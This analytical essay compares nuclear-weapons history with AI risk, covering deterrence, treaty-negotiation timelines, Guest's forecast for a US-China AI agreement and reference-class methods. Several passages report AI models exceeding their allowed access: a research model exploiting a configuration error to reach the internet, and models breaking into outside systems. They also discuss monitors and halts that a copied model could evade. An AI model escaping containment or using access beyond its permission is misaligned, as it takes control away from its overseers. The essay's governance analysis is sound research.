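The threat of retaliation could still deter a government from deliberately using AI for a devastating attack, provided the victim could identify the attacker. It's much less clear whom the threat would deter in an accident, since a model has no population or territory to lose and its developer didn't intend the harm. Lawsuits and lost customers may make a company more careful, but the nuclear record contains no evidence about how well these pressures work.

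*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains the difference with a small model of a state considering a nuclear first strike. With probability π, the strike disarms the enemy and the state gains V. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and causes damage D. The state loses I by striking, whatever the outcome, and nothing by waiting. Striking is better than waiting only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. If π is 0.1, D is 100 and I is 1, V must be greater than 910. Doubling D raises that threshold to 1,810, so more destructive weapons make an attack less attractive.

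*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that waiting is no longer safe in the race to build artificial general intelligence. If the leader succeeds, it dominates the follower completely, and if the leader loses control of the AI, the follower suffers the disaster too. A larger possible disaster therefore doesn't restrain a state the way a larger Soviet arsenal restrained the United States. The argument assumes that the first developer gains total dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome countermeasures by nuclear-armed rivals, and others who think espionage would soon erase any lead.

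### The proposal to disable rival projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a kind of deterrence that would apply before anyone finishes building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could strike first and survive the retaliation.

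As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains, a state that builds superintelligence threatens its rivals if it keeps control of it and threatens everyone if it loses control, so rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy facilities among the possible means. If every power expects its rivals to stop such a project, none should try to build superintelligence.

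Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect parallel for threats to disable AI projects. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, so it doesn't need to know when the attack is coming, but a state that wants to disable an AI project has to notice in time that the project is close to success. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. A government could therefore strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

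Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to this arrangement, because mutual threats would slow both sides' projects, whereas a race would speed them up. But they worry about military escalation, and they argue that the arrangement could become dangerously unstable if developers learned to protect their projects from sabotage and cyberattack, because rivals could then threaten them only with missiles.

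*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. It concludes that threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them, and that governments would do better to make them stable. Nuclear history only partly supports this prediction about how states behave. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States didn't bomb the Soviet nuclear project between 1945 and 1949, even though it was the only country with nuclear weapons for most of that time. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons, so a strike on either one's data centres would be far riskier than the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran were.

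Even a stable version would do little about the failures seen so far. The Hugging Face break-in came from a routine test. A foreign government would have had no warning of it and little reason to threaten anyone over it.

### Last year's safety and next year's model

Each nuclear weapon design stayed in service for years or decades, so a year without an accident was evidence about the next year, when the weapons were mostly the same. But AI companies replace their best models within months.

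One way to allow for this is to assume that evidence loses half its value every year. The latest quiet year counts in full and each earlier year counts half as much as the one after it, so the four years since ChatGPT count as 1.875. The rule of succession then gives an annual risk of 26 percent, and the Jeffreys prior gives 17 percent. The total can never exceed two years, however long the quiet lasts, so the estimates can never fall below 25 and 17 percent. Those floors come from the starting assumptions and are not evidence that the risk is that high. A forecaster who believes AI changes this fast therefore needs evidence other than quiet years to justify a lower estimate.

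The obvious alternative is to test each new model, but tests can miss things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. A limited internal trial revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests. In its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI accepts that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear during development, before release.

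Unlike weapons engineers, who could not feasibly crash armed bombers repeatedly to study the outcomes, AI developers can run a model through hundreds of thousands of trials in a few weeks. The results are good evidence about that model in those conditions, but much weaker evidence about its successor.

### The September pause and who reports incidents

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the containment failure that led to the company's second pause. EconoTimes reports that a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected this, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and fixed the error.

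The episode is partly reassuring, because the monitors worked and the company stopped. It is also worrying, because the company had already strengthened its testing environments after the Hugging Face incident, and according to Kahn those upgrades proved insufficient. OpenAI has since cut its research models off from the live internet during training. It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output from its most capable research models also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. This automatic stop resembles the weak links in later nuclear weapons, which disable the weapon when a fire destroys them.

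News of AI incidents has come out much faster than news of nuclear ones. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications within months, while the false nuclear alert of 28 May 1980 stayed secret for 32 years. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, also mentions Meta's disclosure that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company set up its environment wrongly.

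Quick disclosure of AI incidents doesn't guarantee a complete record. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the firms those companies' agents had broken into. Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for compulsory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but European rules don't require an independent investigation. Within OpenAI, employees can propose disclosing an incident, and a company safety group settles any disagreement.

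Governments are trying to fill the gaps. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law asks companies to disclose evidence about their safety practices and gives public bodies a role in checking it, partly so that later laws can be better informed. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it has put an official in charge of designing a process. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary. GovAI wants compulsory reports to cover near misses and failures during training and internal use.

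These changes will make trends hard to interpret. If reported incidents rise in 2027, models may have become harder to control, or companies may have begun to report more. A longer list of incidents doesn't necessarily mean that more is going wrong, which is also true of the Pentagon's list of nuclear accidents.

### Two readings of the nuclear record

A hopeful forecaster can point out that much went wrong with nuclear weapons without causing a catastrophe. Hostile states kept tens of thousands of them, bombers crashed with bombs aboard, and computers falsely reported attacks. The barriers to catastrophe held even where organisations were careless, and engineers improved the weapons afterwards. AI developers have also begun to pause and make repairs after failures that caused little known harm. Governments might go further out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses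 game theory to argue that if states expect a loss of control to be harmful enough, each is better off with a moratorium on superintelligence. It also finds signs that states increasingly fear such harm.

This reading assumes that whatever protected people from nuclear weapons has an AI counterpart. That protection came partly from fear of retaliation and partly from physical safeguards such as one-point safety, which works regardless of what a bomb's crew does. No developer has shown that a highly capable model has a comparable property, and OpenAI doesn't claim that its testing environments are impossible to breach.

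A worried forecaster can reply that nuclear weapons were easier to manage than AI. They had few owners, needed rare materials, stayed idle until someone acted, and changed slowly. Even so, a single switch may have prevented a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro. AI lacks most of those advantages, so if similar organisations handle it, the annual risk of disaster should be higher than for nuclear weapons.

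That argument depends on the untested premise that a loss of control over an AI agent can grow into a catastrophe. Nobody doubted what a 4-megaton bomb would do if it exploded, but the AI incidents disclosed so far have led to leaked images, break-ins and some useless visa forms. Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from the frequency of critical AI incidents to one that kills everybody. He got between zero and 0.1 percent, and described the fit as tenuous and poor. Developers can also switch off a misbehaving model, while a bomb's explosion can't be undone. But the 35-second halt at OpenAI works only on computers that the company controls, so it would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

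## How long arms control agreements took, and what that suggests for AI

The first major treaty to restrict nuclear weapons came 18 years after the first nuclear weapon, but the talks that produced it took less than five years. Someone forecasting an agreement on AI could use either figure. The longer one covers the years when governments did not want a deal or could not see how to make one, as well as the negotiations.

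### From the first weapon and from the first meeting

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | Years since Trinity | Length of talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | 18 | 4 years 9 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | 23 | 2 years 10 months |
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | 27 | 2 years 6 months |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 42 | 6 years |
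| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | 46 | 9 years 1 month |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | 51 | 2 years 8 months |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | 65 | 11 months |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was meant to ban underground tests too. SALT I, START I and New START limited American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range weapons, and SALT I also limited missile defences. The INF Treaty abolished the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

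The talks lasted just over four years on average, with a median of just under three. Some of the starting dates are debatable. The table counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks from the first American draft, but they would have lasted almost ten years if counted from 1958, when Ireland proposed the idea at the United Nations. New START was quick partly because its negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from START I.

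Only the first row of the Trinity column is much use to a forecaster, because it shows how long the first agreement on a new technology took. That was 18 years, or 14 counting from when a second country had the bomb. New START came 65 years after the first bomb because START I had just expired, so its figure doesn't show how long it takes to devise limits on missiles.

The length of arms control talks only partly reflects how long the bargaining took, because much of the time was spent waiting for leaders to want an agreement. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over a test ban for nearly five years, then settled the text in Moscow in about ten days in July 1963. In the INF talks, the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 and did not return to negotiations until March 1985.

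### How long the agreements lasted

A signature is not the end of the process either, because most treaties take effect only after legislatures approve them.

| Agreement | In force | Delay after signature | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1963 | 2 months | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1970 | 1 year 8 months | Still in force |
| SALT I | October 1972 | 4 months | Missile limits expired after 5 years; the US left the treaty on missile defences after 30 |
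| INF Treaty | June 1988 | 6 months | Ended after 31 years, when the US withdrew |
| START I | December 1994 | 3 years 4 months | Expired after 15 years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Never | | Still waiting for ratifications after 30 years |
| New START | February 2011 | 10 months | Expired after 15 years |

START I was slow to take effect because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, leaving weapons in four countries. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has not taken effect because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States, have never ratified it. The two treaties still in force each have more than a hundred members. Every agreement in the table that was only between Washington and Moscow has ended.

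New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. It had a ten-year term and allowed a single five-year extension, which the two governments agreed to in 2021. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, The Republic reports. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over Western support for Ukraine but promised to respect the limits. The Biden administration also kept to them, though it took some countermeasures, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

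In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently never replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called the same day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that his officials wanted China in the talks as well. No such talks were under way that month. Six days after the treaty expired, Wolf (2026) reported that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

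New START was in force for 15 years, but inspectors visited bases for only about nine of them, and both sides took full part for only 12. The limits stayed in place after the means of checking them were gone. The lower numbers are more useful for forecasting how long an AI agreement would work, as opposed to how long it would formally be in force.

### The Baruch Plan

Efforts to bring nuclear weapons under international control began before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished. That September two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. Such ideas became official American policy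 within a year of Trinity (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

The most detailed version was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants drafted for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own all the world's fissionable raw material and run every dangerous activity, from mines to reactors. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

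Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He added swift punishment for violators, removed the right of permanent members of the Security Council to veto that punishment, and returned mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted to survey Soviet uranium resources first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and the state of its research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet Union proposed instead that all states destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, which meant that the United States would disarm first. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan,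 while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning any of several causes would have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years and saw little reason to give it up. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Better diplomacy could not have fixed the underlying problem, which was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to find and bomb Soviet facilities.

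The argument is convincing about 1946, though Zaidi and Dafoe warn that it rests on a single case, for which Soviet sources are much thinner than American ones. They also say the outcome might have been different if, for example, Stalin had died in 1945, the two sides had quarreled less over Europe and Asia, or they had been equal in military power, as they later were.

### What made agreement possible

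The inspection problem eased because technology let each side watch the other from outside its borders. In the test ban talks, the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered three. The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. SALT I relied on satellites to count missile silos, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Soviet Union did not let American inspectors into its missile bases, or let them be stationed outside a missile factory, until the INF Treaty, 41 years after the Baruch Plan. In each case negotiators limited the treaty to what they could check, and the list of things they could check grew slowly.

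Rough equality in weapons mattered for some agreements and not others. In 1963 the United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but that year's ban on atmospheric testing didn't require either side to give any up. A cap on missiles would have locked in the Soviet Union's disadvantage. The SALT talks began in 1969, around the time the Soviet Union matched the American number of land-based long-range missiles.

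The Cuban missile crisis is the usual explanation for the timing of the first treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline within eight months of the crisis, and signed the test ban in less than ten. But the Soviet Union was also falling out with China, which opposed the treaty and was about to test its own bomb, so it's hard to say how much fear from the crisis contributed to the agreements.

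### Guest's estimate for an AI agreement

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, used the record of past treaties to forecast how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules for training AI. He considered a demanding agreement, with intrusive verification, that would regulate large training runs to prevent a catastrophe from AI that pursues aims its developers never intended. His forecast applies only after what he calls a "risk awareness moment", when alarm about extreme risks is so high that drastic measures become politically possible.

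He combined five reference classes:

| Reference class | Weight | Average years | Weight × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia on strategic nuclear weapons | 10 percent | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20 percent | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Inspection agreements between richer non-nuclear states and the International Atomic Energy Agency | 20 percent | 9.4 | 1.88 |
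| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20 percent | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30 percent | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Total | 100 percent | | 4.54 |

Guest originally pasted the longest time in each class into the column of averages, but later corrected the table. The corrected figures match his total of about 4.5 years, so the error didn't affect his estimate.

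He then lowered the estimate to four years, with a 90 percent range from two to eight, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to move faster than the negotiators of past treaties. He kept the adjustment small because leaders might also stall while they learned which safety measures worked. He put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40 percent, assuming alarm in both the United States and China and a strong push from campaigners. To get this figure, he multiplied a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies settle on an offer by a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China follow.

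Guest did not combine the two forecasts. If four years is the median, half of the serious negotiations would end in a signature within four years and 5 percent within two. Multiplying those shares by 40 percent gives a 20 percent chance of an agreement within four years of the alarm and a 2 percent chance within two.

### How well the method holds up

The inspection agreements took the longest on average, and they contribute more than 40 percent of the overall weighted average with a fifth of the weight. Guest timed them from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty until its agreement took effect, but he timed the other classes from the first proposal or formal meeting to signature. The inspection figure therefore includes ratification and simple delay by states with no bomb to hide. Dropping this class and rescaling the other weights lowers the overall average to 3.3 years.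 The five class averages are also less independent than they look, because the great-power agreements are a subset of the multilateral ones, and those two classes together have half the weight.

A more serious weakness is that every case in the five classes ended in an agreement. Guest assumes that serious talks would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first, but nuclear talks have often failed. The Baruch negotiations lasted about six months before the vote. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on a comprehensive test ban from 1977 to 1980 and gave up. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva approved a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, but there is still no treaty.

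A rough correction is to divide all the years spent negotiating, including those in failed talks, by the number of agreements reached. The seven agreements in the first table took 28.8 years of talks, or one agreement per 4.1 years. Adding the Baruch and 1977 talks, which produced no agreement, gives one per 4.6 years. Adding the 31 years since the fissile material mandate gives one per nine years. This last step is debatable because the conference has spent nearly all of that time unable to start negotiations, but forecasters need to account for such stalls. The choice between an estimate of about four years and one of nine depends mostly on whether stalled years are included.

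The choice of starting point is as big a problem as the missing failures. Guest counts from the moment of alarm and expects formal talks to begin within months. That happened after Hiroshima, when the Baruch Plan reached the United Nations ten months later, but the first treaty took 18 years. Measured from the Cuban crisis, the same treaty took less than ten months, helped by the earlier negotiations. The first interval is longer than Guest's range of two to eight years, and the second is shorter. A defender could fairly say that the 1946 talks were never serious and so belong to the 60 percent of cases in which Guest expects nothing to happen, but nobody could have been sure of that in early 1946.

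Guest's 40 percent estimate is not based on a reference class. He looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements between states come about and found none, so he relied on his own judgement.

### Checking chips and checking software

Guest's agreement would work through computing power, because a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips in one place or closely linked. This makes AI look more like missiles, since satellites can find a big data centre as they once found silos. But unlike a silo, which had one use, a data centre can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one or answer customers' questions, and it looks the same from above in each case.

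Inspectors would therefore need evidence from the chips themselves. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for this, which Guest cites as a model for his own. Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the whole run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched the declared run. Because a fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, the scheme could ease the dilemma of 1946, when any inspection thorough enough to work would have revealed too much. It would also require governments to know where most of the chips were. Guest thought developing such monitoring was the most promising way to prepare before an alarm.

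Restrictions on software are much harder to verify. A rule against a particular training method or a dangerous ability would require inspectors to examine code and test models, and anyone with enough access to test a model thoroughly may be able to steal it. Copies of a finished model can also be stored anywhere. A verifiable agreement is likely to cover large training runs and leave out what people do with models afterwards, much as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests.

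SALT I shows a risk of limits of this kind. It capped missile launchers because satellites could count them, but it did not cap warheads. The United States had begun fitting missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1970, during the talks, and the Soviet Union followed. Both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads under the cap. A limit on training could likewise push developers towards whatever it does not cover, such as running finished models for longer on each problem.

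### Companies, warnings and speed

Zaidi and Dafoe list private ownership as one of the main differences between AI and the early bomb. Governments built every nuclear weapon and could promise to stop. A government that signs an AI agreement also has to make companies obey it, and inspections could expose those companies' trade secrets as well as military secrets. But a company can act without a treaty or a legislature's approval, as OpenAI did when it decided to pause training in September 2026.

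They also point out that AI may do no visible harm before governments try to control it, whereas everyone who discussed the Baruch Plan knew what had happened to Hiroshima. This makes an early agreement on AI less likely, though the nuclear record is ambiguous about how much a disaster helps. The Baruch Plan failed even though it followed the destruction of two cities, while the Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which destroyed none. Some other differences favour agreement on AI. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers knew more about each other and had more compatible economic systems than the United States and the Soviet Union had. But a cap on warheads is easier to accept than a cap on AI, because a nuclear power gains little from more warheads once it can be sure of retaliating, while more capable AI has no obvious point at which it stops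 being useful.

The speed of AI progress, more than any other difference, makes the length of nuclear talks a less reliable guide to AI. If the United States and China began formal talks on a limit in December 2026, they would sign in November 2027 at New START's pace, in October 2029 at the median pace of the seven treaties, and in December 2030 by Guest's estimate. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, models would handle tasks 4, 70 and more than 400 times as long by those dates, respectively. The trend is too uncertain to rely on for four years, but negotiators would clearly be drafting limits for systems that did not exist yet. A cap set in units of computing power would also become outdated. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a cap that negotiators wrote at the start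 of four-year talks would by the end permit abilities that had originally needed 16 times the capped amount.

One answer is to agree on a procedure for changing the limits instead of on fixed numbers.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only when developers can show that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested using perplexity as the yardstick, an idea that came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among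 ten equally likely ones.

Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use as a measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which could make a model much better at carrying out tasks while hardly changing its score for predicting text. SALT's limits on launchers had the same problem. Publishing the figures was still a useful step, because in 1946 the Americans and Soviets refused to reveal even how many bombs or how much uranium they had.

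The exchange doesn't fit any of Guest's reference classes. Companies could agree on a limit faster than governments, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a voluntary limit binds only those who join. The limit wouldn't hold for long unless Chinese developers, who are only months behind, also took part.

During President Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the leaders met again, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries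 would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. At the wider summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that competition would not affect this agreement and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

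The closest nuclear precedent for the incident channel is the hotline of 1963, which needed no inspectors and limited no weapons. The pledge on military decisions is more ambitious but would be very hard to check, since an outsider can't tell whether a person or a program chose a target. None of these measures would restrict how capable a model may become. The test ban took four years and nine months from the start of negotiations to signing. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but negotiations on a limit on AI have not started.

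## How nuclear figures can enter a numerical forecast about AI

Scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons are rarely looking for a number. The 43 works in Hatz's review mostly take concepts, warnings and policy ideas from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

Hatz gives examples of each. Stafford and colleagues combine the theories of arms races and patent races, and find that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Boudreaux and colleagues say the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so they expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's idea of international control.

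None of these uses requires AI to be much like a bomb. The warning from the Baruch Plan would be just as useful if the talks had lasted two years instead of six months, but a forecaster who borrowed the length of the talks would get an estimate four times as long. Hatz's conclusion is about research on governing AI, not forecasting. She left out works that made no recommendations, so her review would have missed most pure forecasts.

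*Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, because the cases can be few and the similarities weak. Such an analogy can supply a concept, but using a number from it in a forecast also requires the same kind of event, a matching unit, similar causes, and enough cases to show how much the outcome varies.

### The problem of a single case

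Nuclear weapons are one technology, and they have not caused a global catastrophe. If the whole nuclear age counts as one trial, the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/2, or a 25 percent chance that the next technology of this kind will cause one. This is a chance per technology, so it is consistent with the 0.6 percent a year that the same prior gives for nuclear use when each of the 81 years counts as a trial.

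The 25 percent figure comes mostly from the prior. With no cases, the prior gives 50 percent, and a single case can only halve that. To get a lower figure, a forecaster has to add other technologies to the class.

| Technologies in the class, none catastrophic | Jeffreys prior | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 percent | 33 percent |
| 3 | 13 percent | 20 percent |
| 7 | 6 percent | 11 percent |
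| 20 | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| 81 | 0.6 percent | 1.2 percent |

A reference class of seven technologies might contain nuclear weapons, poison gas, biological weapons, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, particle colliders and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Someone who thinks colliders were never dangerous would remove them. Someone else might replace colliders with the coal-fired steam engine and count climate change as a catastrophe, which makes one catastrophe among the seven and raises the estimate from 6 to 19 percent. Adding the toaster would lower the estimate, even though nobody considers toasters evidence about AI. The nuclear record is the same in each case, so the estimate depends on which other technologies are included.

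The nuclear entry is also provisional. A technology counts as harmless only until it causes a catastrophe, and nuclear weapons still could.

### Freitas-Groff's count of threatening inventions

Freitas-Groff made the most explicit attempt to choose which inventions to group with nuclear weapons. He picked from a list of historic inventions those for which he could construct a story in which they led to something like extinction. None of them had done so. He then applied the Jeffreys prior, which gives a probability of 1/(2 + 2n) for n inventions and no extinctions.

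He estimated the chance of extinction within 50 years of a threatening invention by counting the inventions in three ways. The numbers of cases below follow from his formula.

| What he counted | Cases | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.61 percent |
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0 percent |
| Past inventions, if they seemed threatening as often as today's emerging technologies do | About 7 | 6.33 percent |

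His weighted mean is 3.94 percent, and the tenfold range depends on when two inventions count as separate cases and how alarming a story must be to qualify. He also calculated the highest true rate at which a clean record of this length would still have at least a 1 percent chance of occurring. That limit is 5.5 percent with 81 cases and 49 percent with seven, so the shorter lists rule out only high rates.

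The figures also depend on Freitas-Groff's list, which he admits is subjective. He expects them to be too high because they ignore facts such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years, and he suggests treating them more as an upper limit. This is a reasonable comment on the prior, but it assumes that past survival is relevant to a new technology, which is the point in dispute.

The same method depends less on the prior when the event has sometimes happened. Freitas-Groff also estimated the chance that a major invention transforms the world within 50 years, as a few have. The result still depends on which inventions are counted. He got 17.8 percent for inventions that looked potentially transformative and 1.25 percent for a broader list of historic inventions, a 14-fold difference.

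Nuclear war also appears in another of his classes, extinction threats that researchers have tried to measure. He uses a published estimate that puts the chance of a nuclear war that ends human life or permanently ruins civilisation at 1 in 2 million a year. The average for that class is about 0.005 percent over 50 years, about 700 times lower than the average for threatening inventions. A forecaster could therefore cite nuclear weapons in support of either average.

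In his overall estimate, Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to a different class, what happened to other species when more intelligent ones appeared, which has an average of 6.7 percent. Combining all his classes gives 3.75 percent with an ordinary weighted average, but 0.03 percent with a geometric mean, because very low estimates have much more influence on a geometric mean. When classes disagree by several orders of magnitude, the choice of averaging method can affect the forecast more than any evidence from the nuclear record.

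### Picking a class to suit the argument

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, uses "reference class tennis" to describe an argument in which each side offers its own reference class. The economist Robin Hanson had compared the next big change in growth to four earlier ones (the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and projected an economy that doubled every week or two. Another writer classed belief in such a change with prophecies of a new world, which he said had always failed. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as well compare self-improving AI with the origin of life. Whoever turned out to be right could then say that AI had belonged in his class all along.

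Forecasters can easily find figures in nuclear history to support the view they already hold. An optimist about an AI treaty can cite New START's 11 months of talks, and a pessimist can cite the 18-year wait for the first major treaty.

Yudkowsky also complains that people use the outside view to end arguments, by naming a class, taking its average, and treating any further reasoning about the case as a bias. He accepts the outside view for homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they correctly said that they had finished it one day before the deadline. The earlier essays were similar to one another and to the new one, so they were draws "from the same barrel". Yudkowsky doubts that anything comparable exists for self-improving AI, and prefers to reason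 about causes and accept vague predictions.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments and had never tried to stop the discussion. He thinks the inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's categories are. He also distinguishes warning that a type of argument is usually weak from refusing to hear it.

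Freitas-Groff answers both complaints by arguing that a reference class should start the discussion, and that even a long exchange of classes is informative because some are more plausible than others. He adds that the exchange shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. In his own results, the case for worry depends heavily on the comparison with humans' effect on other animals.

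Kokotajlo attributes much of the trouble to the term "outside view". He found people using it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction, and plain intuition. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, yet all of them benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He would keep reference classes and drop the term. A critical reader replied that the term marks a useful distinction and that asking people what they mean by it would be enough.

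Yudkowsky's barrel metaphor is a better guide than his general distrust of analogy because it explains why some nuclear figures are more useful than others. Nuclear treaty talks are a small set of broadly similar events, often between the same two governments, and talks on an AI treaty would share some of their difficulties. The nuclear age as a whole is a single case, and a forecaster has to choose which other cases to group it with.

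### A forecast from start to finish

Treaty talks are therefore a sensible subject for a worked example. If the United States and China open formal talks on a verifiable limit on large AI training runs, what is the chance that they sign an agreement within four years?

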